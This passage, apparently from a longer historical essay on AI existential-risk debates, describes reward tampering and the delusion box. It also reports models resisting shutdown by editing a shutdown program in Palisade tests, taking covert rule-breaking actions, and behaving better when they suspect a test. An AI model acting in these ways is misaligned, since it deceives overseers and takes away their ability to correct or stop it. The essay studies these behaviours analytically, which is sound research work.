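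One person who replied to Barnett relied on far fewer assumptions than MIRI did. This person wrote that people can probably build something much smarter than themselves, that it could transform the world, and that nobody knows how to make sure the result is good, which is reason enough for caution. Barnett accepted this argument. He agreed that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, and objected only to inferring from this a chance of doom above 80%. His own estimate of less than 20% was also a judgement about machines that nobody had built. If he meant anything close to 20%, his estimate was several times Carlsmith's initial estimate of 5%.

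## How proponents defended reasoning about machines not yet built

People have often worked out what a machine could do long before anyone could build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel runs out)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres a second. To reach that speed, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second must weigh about 14 times as much at launch as it does empty, even with no air resistance or gravity to overcome, so fuel has to make up 93% of its launch weight. A reader of Tsiolkovsky could have worked this out 54 years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

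*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, argued for studying advanced AI through exploratory engineering. This means working out from known theory what a system that can't yet be built could or could not do. The article was written by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. They took the term from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his designs for molecular machines.

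Besides spaceflight, Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described the powers and limits of computers before engineers had built one. They also cited Richard Feynman, who pointed out in 1959 that physics allows someone to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

Proponents thought AI safety needed reasoning about machines not yet built because its existing methods, testing and mathematical proofs about software, apply only to particular systems that already exist. They also wanted to counter the view that software can't do much harm because it is only a tool. For example, on 1 August 2012, automated trading programs lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million and nearly bankrupted it.

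Muehlhauser and Hibbard chose precedents that had worked, as Gray did with the Wright brothers. But nobody has built the factories that Drexler himself proposed, which would assemble products molecule by molecule, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could. Exploratory engineering can show that physics permits a device, but not whether or when anyone will build it.

AI also lacks an equivalent of Tsiolkovsky's equation, which holds for every rocket because every rocket obeys the laws of motion. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged pushing Drexler's idea a bit beyond its original definition. They started from a mathematical definition of an agent and asked what any agent that fits it would do. Even a rigorous answer may not apply to a real machine that doesn't fit the mathematical definition.

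### An agent that can fake its own rewards

The definition they used derives from AIXI, an ideal agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable universe consistent with its observations, gives simpler universes more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard said the results they cited also hold for versions that need only finite computation. A rough approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man.

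Proponents' main example came from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They started from the fact that a machine in the real world can usually interfere with its own inputs. At each step, their agent acts and receives an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world to represent any means of altering those inputs. The agent writes the box's program, so it can make the box always report a reward of 1.

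Whether it will do so depends on p, the probability the agent assigns to such a box existing, and r, the average reward the agent would earn honestly if the box does exist.

expected reward with the box: at least p

expected reward without it: at most p × r + (1 − p)

The second line favors honest behavior, because it assumes that an agent in a world without a box earns the maximum by behaving well. The box is still the better choice when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sure enough, so it ends up using the box unless honest behavior already earns the maximum.

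The argument also assumes that the agent loses nothing by using the box and cares only about the reward it observes. If a designer wanted a clean house and rewarded the agent for cleaning, the agent would end up with no reason to clean.

Ring and Orseau then considered three other agents. One designed to observe a particular goal being reached will fake the observation. One designed to predict correctly will feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the agent designed to learn about its environment avoids relying on the box, since it learns nothing from data it has made up.

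Next they let the world overwrite the agent's code. If an agent already gets the maximum reward from its box, it can lose that reward only if someone changes or deletes it. They argued that, in a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This is a formal example of instrumental convergence, because nobody gave the reward-seeking agent the goal of surviving.

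Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote that Ring and Orseau had shown that some agents would behave "like drug addicts". That is slightly too strong, because Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard had earlier written that these fell short of complete proofs.

The analysis also suggested remedies. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should judge its success by its model of the world instead of by its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote but believed were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness, and a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him because he would know it was a film. An agent built on this principle has no reason to fake its observations, since that would only make its model worse.

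Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two small examples and said he had no general proof. The designer must also describe the things that matter, such as people, before the agent has learned how it will represent them. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails.

Daniel Dewey had a related worry, that an agent which depended on people for its rewards would replace them with a more reliable mechanism. He proposed agents that start out uncertain about what to value and treat some observations as evidence about it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard thought the purpose of the method was to produce leads like these. They compared it with the work of Butler Lampson, who in 1973 used theoretical models to identify the problem of keeping a program from leaking the data it handles. Computer security researchers then took up that problem.

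### Trained networks and ideal agents

The delusion box argument applies to an agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring and picks the action that brings the most. A neural network trained with rewards may not do that. During training, an algorithm strengthens whatever connections led to rewarded behaviour. The resulting network has habits and aims that earned reward in the past, but reward itself may not be one of its aims. Alex Turner made this case at length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

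A network that has never tampered with its reward has never had that behaviour strengthened, so it could learn that tampering is possible and still have no motive to try. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Hibbard had noticed that most people know drugs would stimulate the brain's reward circuitry but avoid them because they don't want what addiction would do to their motives.

Later work in the same tradition hasn't removed this gap. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, put an agent on a grid with one special tile. Stepping on it let the agent replace every later reward with about 10^16, far more than it could earn by following the rules. The demonstration illustrates the argument clearly, but its programmer supplied both the tile and an agent that plans for reward, so it doesn't test whether training produces such agents.

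*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the analysis to agents that learn their objective from human feedback. In one hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to find out whether people want rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. The paper argued that humans can see how such exploits would raise the reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't see it too. That is a good reason to think a system would understand the option, but it leaves open Turner's question of whether the system would want to use it.

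Yoshua Bengio, who doubted in 2015 that an intelligence explosion would overcome growing complexity, has since become one of the idea's most prominent defenders. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, makes a conditional argument that tampering with its reward is a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. If such an agent expects to be able to tamper safely one day, it has a reason to preserve itself, gain power and behave well until then.

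Bengio and his colleagues recommend building a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and in 2025 he founded the organisation LawZero to develop one. The proposal resembles the agent whose only goal was to learn, the one design that Ring and Orseau found to behave as intended. Unlike a Scientist AI, however, that agent acts on the world to get information, so it might run harmful experiments.

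### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

Cegłowski opened his talk with a case in which scientists had to trust theory. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. They asked because air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.

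The best-known calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, has found references to an unpublished report from 1943 but hasn't seen it. He thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly as radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that each nucleus offered a target of 2 barns, a unit of area used in nuclear physics. The largest target measured in comparable reactions was about an eighth of a barn.

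Even with that assumption, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the abstract, which states that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

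No bomb of the time could have come close to igniting the air, even though that margin sounds thin. The bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to keep a reaction going. Heating just the nuclei in that ball to 10 MeV would take roughly a million times the energy of the 1945 test. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light, which would quench the reaction.

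Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a spreading detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that an ocean would detonate only if it contained 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as ours do and someone exploded a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

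The 1946 paper gives no probability of disaster. But Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

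Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would yield Compton's probability estimate. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The case shows that physicists with a sound argument could still attach an invented probability to it.

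### How good does the theory have to be?

Cegłowski was right that the physicists could rely on well-understood laws and that nobody has such laws for minds, but the physics was less secure than he made it sound. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions had involved longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects him of playing up the old risk to make his new bomb look safe. Nuclear theory later failed in a related case, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of lawsuits over particle colliders, the scientists who predicted the bomb's power had left out a reaction of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel, and the explosion was far larger than they expected. Because of the same mistake, a later test in the series reached 11 megatons, three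 times the prediction.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who drew attention to Castle Bravo as an example of an incomplete model, argued that any estimate of a very small risk should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is seriously flawed. If this one is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is flawed.

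The same formula can be used against Bostrom's argument. If the argument gives a high probability of catastrophe but may well be flawed, a reader should discount that probability accordingly. The reader must still estimate how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed, and that likelihood is not zero.

The two cases also rest on opposite kinds of assumptions, which weakens the analogy more than the state of the theory does. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would not burn, so the crudeness of their assumptions hardly mattered. The delusion box argument starts from assumptions that favour tampering and concludes that the agent tampers. Designers can learn about a possible fault from such a result, but it cannot show that the fault is likely. To offer the kind of reassurance the 1946 paper did, a theorist would have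 to assume the worst about a superintelligent machine's goals and abilities and still prove it safe, which nobody has done.

Physicists have also had natural evidence of a kind that AI researchers lack. When some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth, two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. One group based its argument on the Moon's survival, and the other on how often stars explode. Kent found neither argument reassuring enough. The second group's main limit on the risk, two in 100 million over ten years, still allowed for 120 deaths in expectation. Even so, the physicists had relevant observations to work from, whereas no planet is known to have had a superintelligence and remained undamaged for a long time.

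The bomb does support the proponents on one point, because a physicist who refused to reason beyond the available experiments could not have said whether it was safe to test. Cegłowski's objection is a reason to trust theories about AI less, but not to abandon theory when the decisive test might be fatal.

### Sandcastles and aeroplanes

Gray, in his reply to Cegłowski for MIRI, made the same point by comparing how hard different ideas are to test. A theory about sandcastles is easy to test by building one. Fully testing a new aeroplane is harder, partly because the pilot may die if the design is bad enough. Risks to the whole of humanity are the hardest to test, so people studying them have to rely heavily on abstract argument, though Gray added that they should test whatever predictions they can.

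His middle case, the aeroplane, shows how much engineers can test before the dangerous trial. The Wright brothers put model wings in a wind tunnel and flew gliders before they fitted an engine. Today's manufacturers bend wings until they snap, with nobody on board. Designers can learn from such tests because they know how a model's behaviour relates to that of the full-sized machine. Nobody has an equally reliable rule for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from a weaker AI's, and such a rule might fail if the stronger system could detect when people were testing it.

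Gray agreed with Cegłowski that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". MIRI responded by asking how someone would solve a problem if they had unlimited computing power. In a passage that Gray quoted, Yudkowsky explained that if a researcher says vaguely that some combination of learning algorithms will produce a good result, nobody can prove the researcher wrong. If the researcher can assume unlimited computing power, he said, they can write the whole idea on a whiteboard, and a colleague can point to the mistake.

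In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that a computer could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. No machine could do this in practice, but researchers now knew what a chess program should compute, and the remaining problem was how to do it efficiently. MIRI's researchers thought that AI safety hadn't reached that stage. They asked, for example, how to program a machine with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. A program that maximises the number of diamonds shown by its cameras may tamper with the cameras instead of making diamonds, and nobody knew how to make it pursue the actual diamonds.

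Unbounded analysis answers part of Cegłowski's complaint about palaces of thought, because other people can find faults in a precise idea. Hutter had defined his agent AIXI exactly, so Ring and Orseau could add one realistic feature and show how the agent would go wrong. But this kind of analysis can refute only a proposed design, not the forecast that people will build a dangerous machine. And a design that works with unlimited computing power may not lead to one that works on a real computer.

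The approach became less influential after machine learning began to advance rapidly, because engineers don't write out a large neural network's goals in a form that theorists can analyse. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The analysis did not give engineers a way to build a safe machine, though MIRI's change of plan doesn't prove that the analysis was wrong.

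### When to start

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, defended early work without relying on AIXI. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he argued from a general feature of optimisation. A machine whose objective covers only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes. For example, a driverless taxi told only to minimise travel time will take corners as fast as the tyres allow, because its objective leaves out the passengers' comfort. Russell concluded that a very capable machine with an incomplete objective could do great damage, and that researchers should treat getting the objective right as part of building AI, just as fusion physicists treat containment as part of their job.

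The same year, Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people wouldn't simply wait for it. The comparison assumes that superintelligence will arrive, which sceptics dispute. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later replied that people were already planning the trip to Mars without having considered what anyone would breathe there. His reply is fair, since several companies had said they aimed to build human-level AI.

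The case for starting early is strongest for work that will be useful whatever the machine is like. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where he and his colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits and lets the owner switch it off when the action would be bad, the average is 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

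This result is as idealised as the delusion box. It requires an owner who knows what is good for him and a robot that can wait without losing anything. The incentive also disappears if the robot becomes certain of what its owner wants. But the result shows that researchers could use theory about unbuilt machines to find safer designs as well as dangers. AI companies have since adopted part of Russell's idea, and routinely train language models on human judgements of which answers are better. They generally haven't built the other part, a machine that remains explicitly uncertain about what people want and defers to them for that reason.

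Brundage, a sympathetic reader, accepted much of this case in 2015. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risk, and he considered the book a model of how to analyse future technology. He also found it highly tentative, which he thought appropriate at such an early stage. But he wasn't sure that controlling superintelligence was the essential task of the age, as Bostrom had called it.

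Brundage was less impressed by Bostrom's practical advice. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but gave little help in deciding which were which. He wanted AI projects to collaborate but didn't explain how competing companies could be persuaded to. None of his better ideas for controlling a superintelligence was detailed enough to implement soon. Brundage thought the book would still be useful if superintelligence never arrived, because it offered insights into making less powerful AI behave ethically. On his reading, Bostrom's reasoning justified a research programme but was not yet a guide to what governments or companies should do.

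### Geist and the history of AI

Edward Moore Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons then at Stanford University, was much less sympathetic. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2015, he argued from AI's history. The field's founders in the 1950s had expected a few basic insights to make machines smarter than people within decades. By the 1980s their successors had learned that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Geist thought these diminishing returns would not prevent human-level AI, but would probably prevent an unstoppable superintelligence from suddenly appearing.

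A planning problem shows why adding computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine has 30 options at every step, looking ahead ten steps means considering 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two steps further. AIXI avoids this limit because its definition gives it unlimited computing power. Geist noted Bostrom's admission that no physical computer could run a perfect reasoner, but complained that Bostrom's superintelligences were still uncomfortably close to one.

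This is a better objection than the general complaint about speculation, because it identifies something missing from idealised agents. It also shows the value of AI's history, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard neglected in favour of more encouraging precedents from physics. But the limit applies to exhaustive search, which a machine can often avoid. Seven months after Geist's review, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by learning which few moves were worth examining. People also manage to plan despite the same explosion of possibilities, so it doesn't limit machines to human-level ability.

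Geist's argument therefore makes a weekend takeoff less plausible but does not show that machines will stop improving near human ability. It has less force against the delusion box, which needs only a machine clever enough to find a way to alter its inputs. Geist also thought that fear of superintelligence distracted people from a nearer danger, the effect quite limited AI might have on the risk of nuclear war.

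### Problems that existing systems already had

By 2016 some researchers who took the long-term risk seriously had decided to argue for safety work with little mention of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that June, four months before Cegłowski's talk. They evidently accepted part of the critics' complaint, since they wrote that a productive discussion of accidents didn't need extreme scenarios, which could make it needlessly speculative and imprecise.

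They used a cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its cameras so that it no longer sees any mess.
- Oversight: its owner has too little time to check everything it does.
- Exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Unfamiliar conditions: what it learned in an office is dangerous on a factory floor.

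Engineers could study all five in the systems they already had, with experiments that might fail. The robot with its cameras off is a more familiar version of Ring and Orseau's agent. Ring and Orseau had themselves mentioned that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to drive in circles. An engineer can watch that happen in an afternoon and try to fix it without settling whether AIXI is a good model.

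Gray contrasted this agenda with MIRI's, saying that it focused on problems that are easier to address in present and near-future systems but still likely to matter in more powerful ones. "Still likely to matter" is a large assumption. A cleaning robot that hides a mess isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a method that stops this might fail on a machine that understood its overseers and had a reason to mislead them. Bostrom's treacherous turn begins at that level of ability. The paper's approach therefore gave up some relevance to superintelligence so that researchers could gather evidence.

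This approach influenced later practice more than any other that proponents defended between 2014 and 2016. In 2017, Christiano and Amodei were among the researchers who developed methods for training AI from human preferences. By 2025, leading AI companies were testing new models for reward hacking before releasing them and publishing some of the results.

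## What later AI systems showed about both sides' claims

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out how seriously experts took Bostrom. He published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, with a subtitle claiming that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied.

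| Answer | Share | Fellows | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | No superintelligence by March 2026 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 | One before March 2026, or none by March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | One before March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | One at any time |

Nobody had built a superintelligence by March 2026, so the Fellows were right not to choose the first answer. It is too early to judge the other answers. The most popular one is the safest for a forecaster because it sets no latest date.

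Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive and then drawn a conclusion about danger. He had called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who gave a later date saw no threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was plainly worried. They wrote that the same logic would lead people to ignore climate change.

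Bostrom's own survey did ask about harm, and among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell also compared the dates in the two surveys and found them consistent. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, repeated this finding on its website.

Dafoe and Russell's reply is right about what Etzioni measured, but it also overstates the evidence slightly. They suggested that his headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Fellows who didn't answer "never" weren't necessarily saying it was certain, and the question was worded as if people would achieve it. "Bad on balance" could also include mass unemployment, so the 15% figure doesn't show how many researchers shared Bostrom's fear of extinction.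 In his November 2016 response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that "time will tell" and stood by the need for data.

Later surveys had more respondents and produced earlier dates. Toby Ord, writing in Nautilus, cites a separate 2016 survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated that survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date moved to 2047, 14 years earlier. The median researcher in 2023 also gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. So experts could think human-level AI was decades away and still see a real danger in it, a distinction Etzioni's survey missed. These forecasts are still opinions, and the change in them mainly shows that AI had advanced faster than the people building it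 expected.

### Is there anything to tweak?

Cegłowski had objected that AI was advancing more through huge collections of data than through better algorithms, and that a trained network offered "no place to recursively tweak" it. His objection would be weaker if better algorithms turned out to account for much of the progress, or if AI systems started to find the improvements themselves.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 since 2019, or by a factor of about two and a half each year. They add that researchers have historically needed ever more computing power to keep finding such improvements, so Cegłowski was right that scale mattered.

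AI has also begun to do a good deal of AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It said that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point was "not inevitable". In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models perform, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that no measured area had reached level 5.

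Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records. They measure work rather than progress, and a company could give AI the quarter of its tasks that matters least. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

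METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then spent 11 weeks checking this with access to confidential data and published its report on 5 November 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure. METR was confident that the cause was not a faster increase in training compute, the explanation that would have best supported Cegłowski's argument. A large new set of data may have helped start the acceleration, but METR didn't think it could explain why the acceleration lasted.

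On a simple reading of METR's figures, AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress falls short of Bostrom's crossover, the point at which the machine contributes more than everyone else combined. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the current 1.9, or a bit under 40%.

Staff who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Either they exaggerated or something else is holding the research back. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go only 1.8 times as fast. There is also reason to suspect exaggeration, because METR had warned in an earlier review of Anthropic's claims, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers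 to such surveys.

Outsiders can't check the most important number. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. She also reports a wider range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Anthropic is therefore close to its own twofold threshold and may have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this assessment, thinks that it has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She quotes Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's central estimate is slightly under twofold, although Anthropic's rule also counts a speed-up that the company expects but has not yet observed.

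### An acceleration that feeds itself

A one-off doubling of the pace isn't an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask the more relevant question, whether progress would go on speeding up if nobody added researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their basic model it depends on two feedback loops:

total feedback = (effect of better algorithms on finding more) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on finding more)

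Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. As an invented example, suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up further improvement by 0.2% and also raises AI capabilities by 0.8%, and each 1% gain in capabilities speeds up further improvement by 0.6%. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Because this is less than 1, growth gradually slows. If the last effect rises from 0.6 to 1.1, the total is 1.08 and growth speeds up without outside help.

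This is a version of Bostrom's equation with measurable quantities. It also corrects I. J. Good's 1965 claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines. Even if a machine did all the research, each improvement might be harder than the last, which could prevent an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for the real world using Epoch's index of AI capabilities. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, compared with about 4 times at 15%. They found signs that the 9% figure was rising, and they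 don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

Their estimate appeared in September, before METR's report, and relies on self-reported gains, which METR distrusts. It is also not fully independent of METR, because its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works there. But the two results can both be true. Anthropic kept adding computing power while its progress sped up, and an acceleration that depends on added computing power may fade if electricity supply or investment doesn't keep up.

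Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving a training program, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly at the narrow abilities without getting much better at the broad ones. This resembles Hanson's earlier doubt that intelligence is a single thing. METR's twofold figure does not settle the question, because it comes from tasks that are easy to measure.

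Cegłowski was right on the narrow point that no model modifies its own network over a weekend. Anthropic's staff train a new model with a lot of help from the old one, and they finished three such training runs between July and October 2026. But he was wrong to infer that trained networks couldn't take part in a feedback loop at all. His suggestion that an AI might need decades of babysitting has held up even less well. Rodriguez recalls that in late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. Two years later, Anthropic said that a newer version could work by itself on building an app for more than 30 hours.

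Gray expected that using machine learning to improve machine learning would produce an impressive feedback loop. That has held up well so far, but his doubling time of weeks has not. The slower version of Bostrom's argument, in which the rise takes a few years, fits the evidence better than the joke robot or the view that no such rise could happen.

Some people now expect the fast version anyway. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the speed-up METR measured has come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025. He adds that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the companies could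 stop. Cunningham and colleagues could not yet confirm whether the acceleration compounds. But both extrapolations give a date, and reaching November 2027 without superintelligence or full self-improvement would count against them.

### Shutdown and secrecy in the laboratory

Bostrom predicted that agents with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If capable models always let people stop them, even when that left a task unfinished, that would be evidence against his prediction.

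In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could alter the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. In later trials with 13 models, some interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

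Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown only because their instructions conflicted. The models were told to finish the problems, but also to accept a shutdown that would stop them finishing. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

Their result is good evidence that those models had no strong drive to preserve themselves. It weakens Bostrom's argument less than it may seem to, because his pi-calculating machine resists being switched off only so that it can go on calculating, which is much like resisting shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. He would have been less likely to predict that one clear sentence could remove the problem, though nobody knows whether that sentence would work on a more capable system with more at stake.

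In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on "covert actions", in which a model secretly breaks a rule or hides something its user would want to know. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time, which fell to 0.4% after training meant to prevent them. Engineers had found a fault and mostly fixed it, as optimists had predicted. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this suspicion itself made models behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

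Later models can also recognise tests, which can make the results less reliable. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't say so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the network activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that test recognition was not yet distorting the results much, but he expected future models to recognise tests better and mention it less.

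The size of that effect matters more than its existence. After the suppression, a model that was only pretending to be safe should behave much worse, while one that is safe whether or not it is observed should behave the same. A modest change suggests that most of the good behaviour was real. Measuring the change also gives critics and believers evidence that could support either side, which records of friendly conversations did not.

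### The attack on Hugging Face

Sceptics could dismiss the results as artificial because experimenters had arranged all these situations, but in July 2026 AI agents did something that nobody had arranged.

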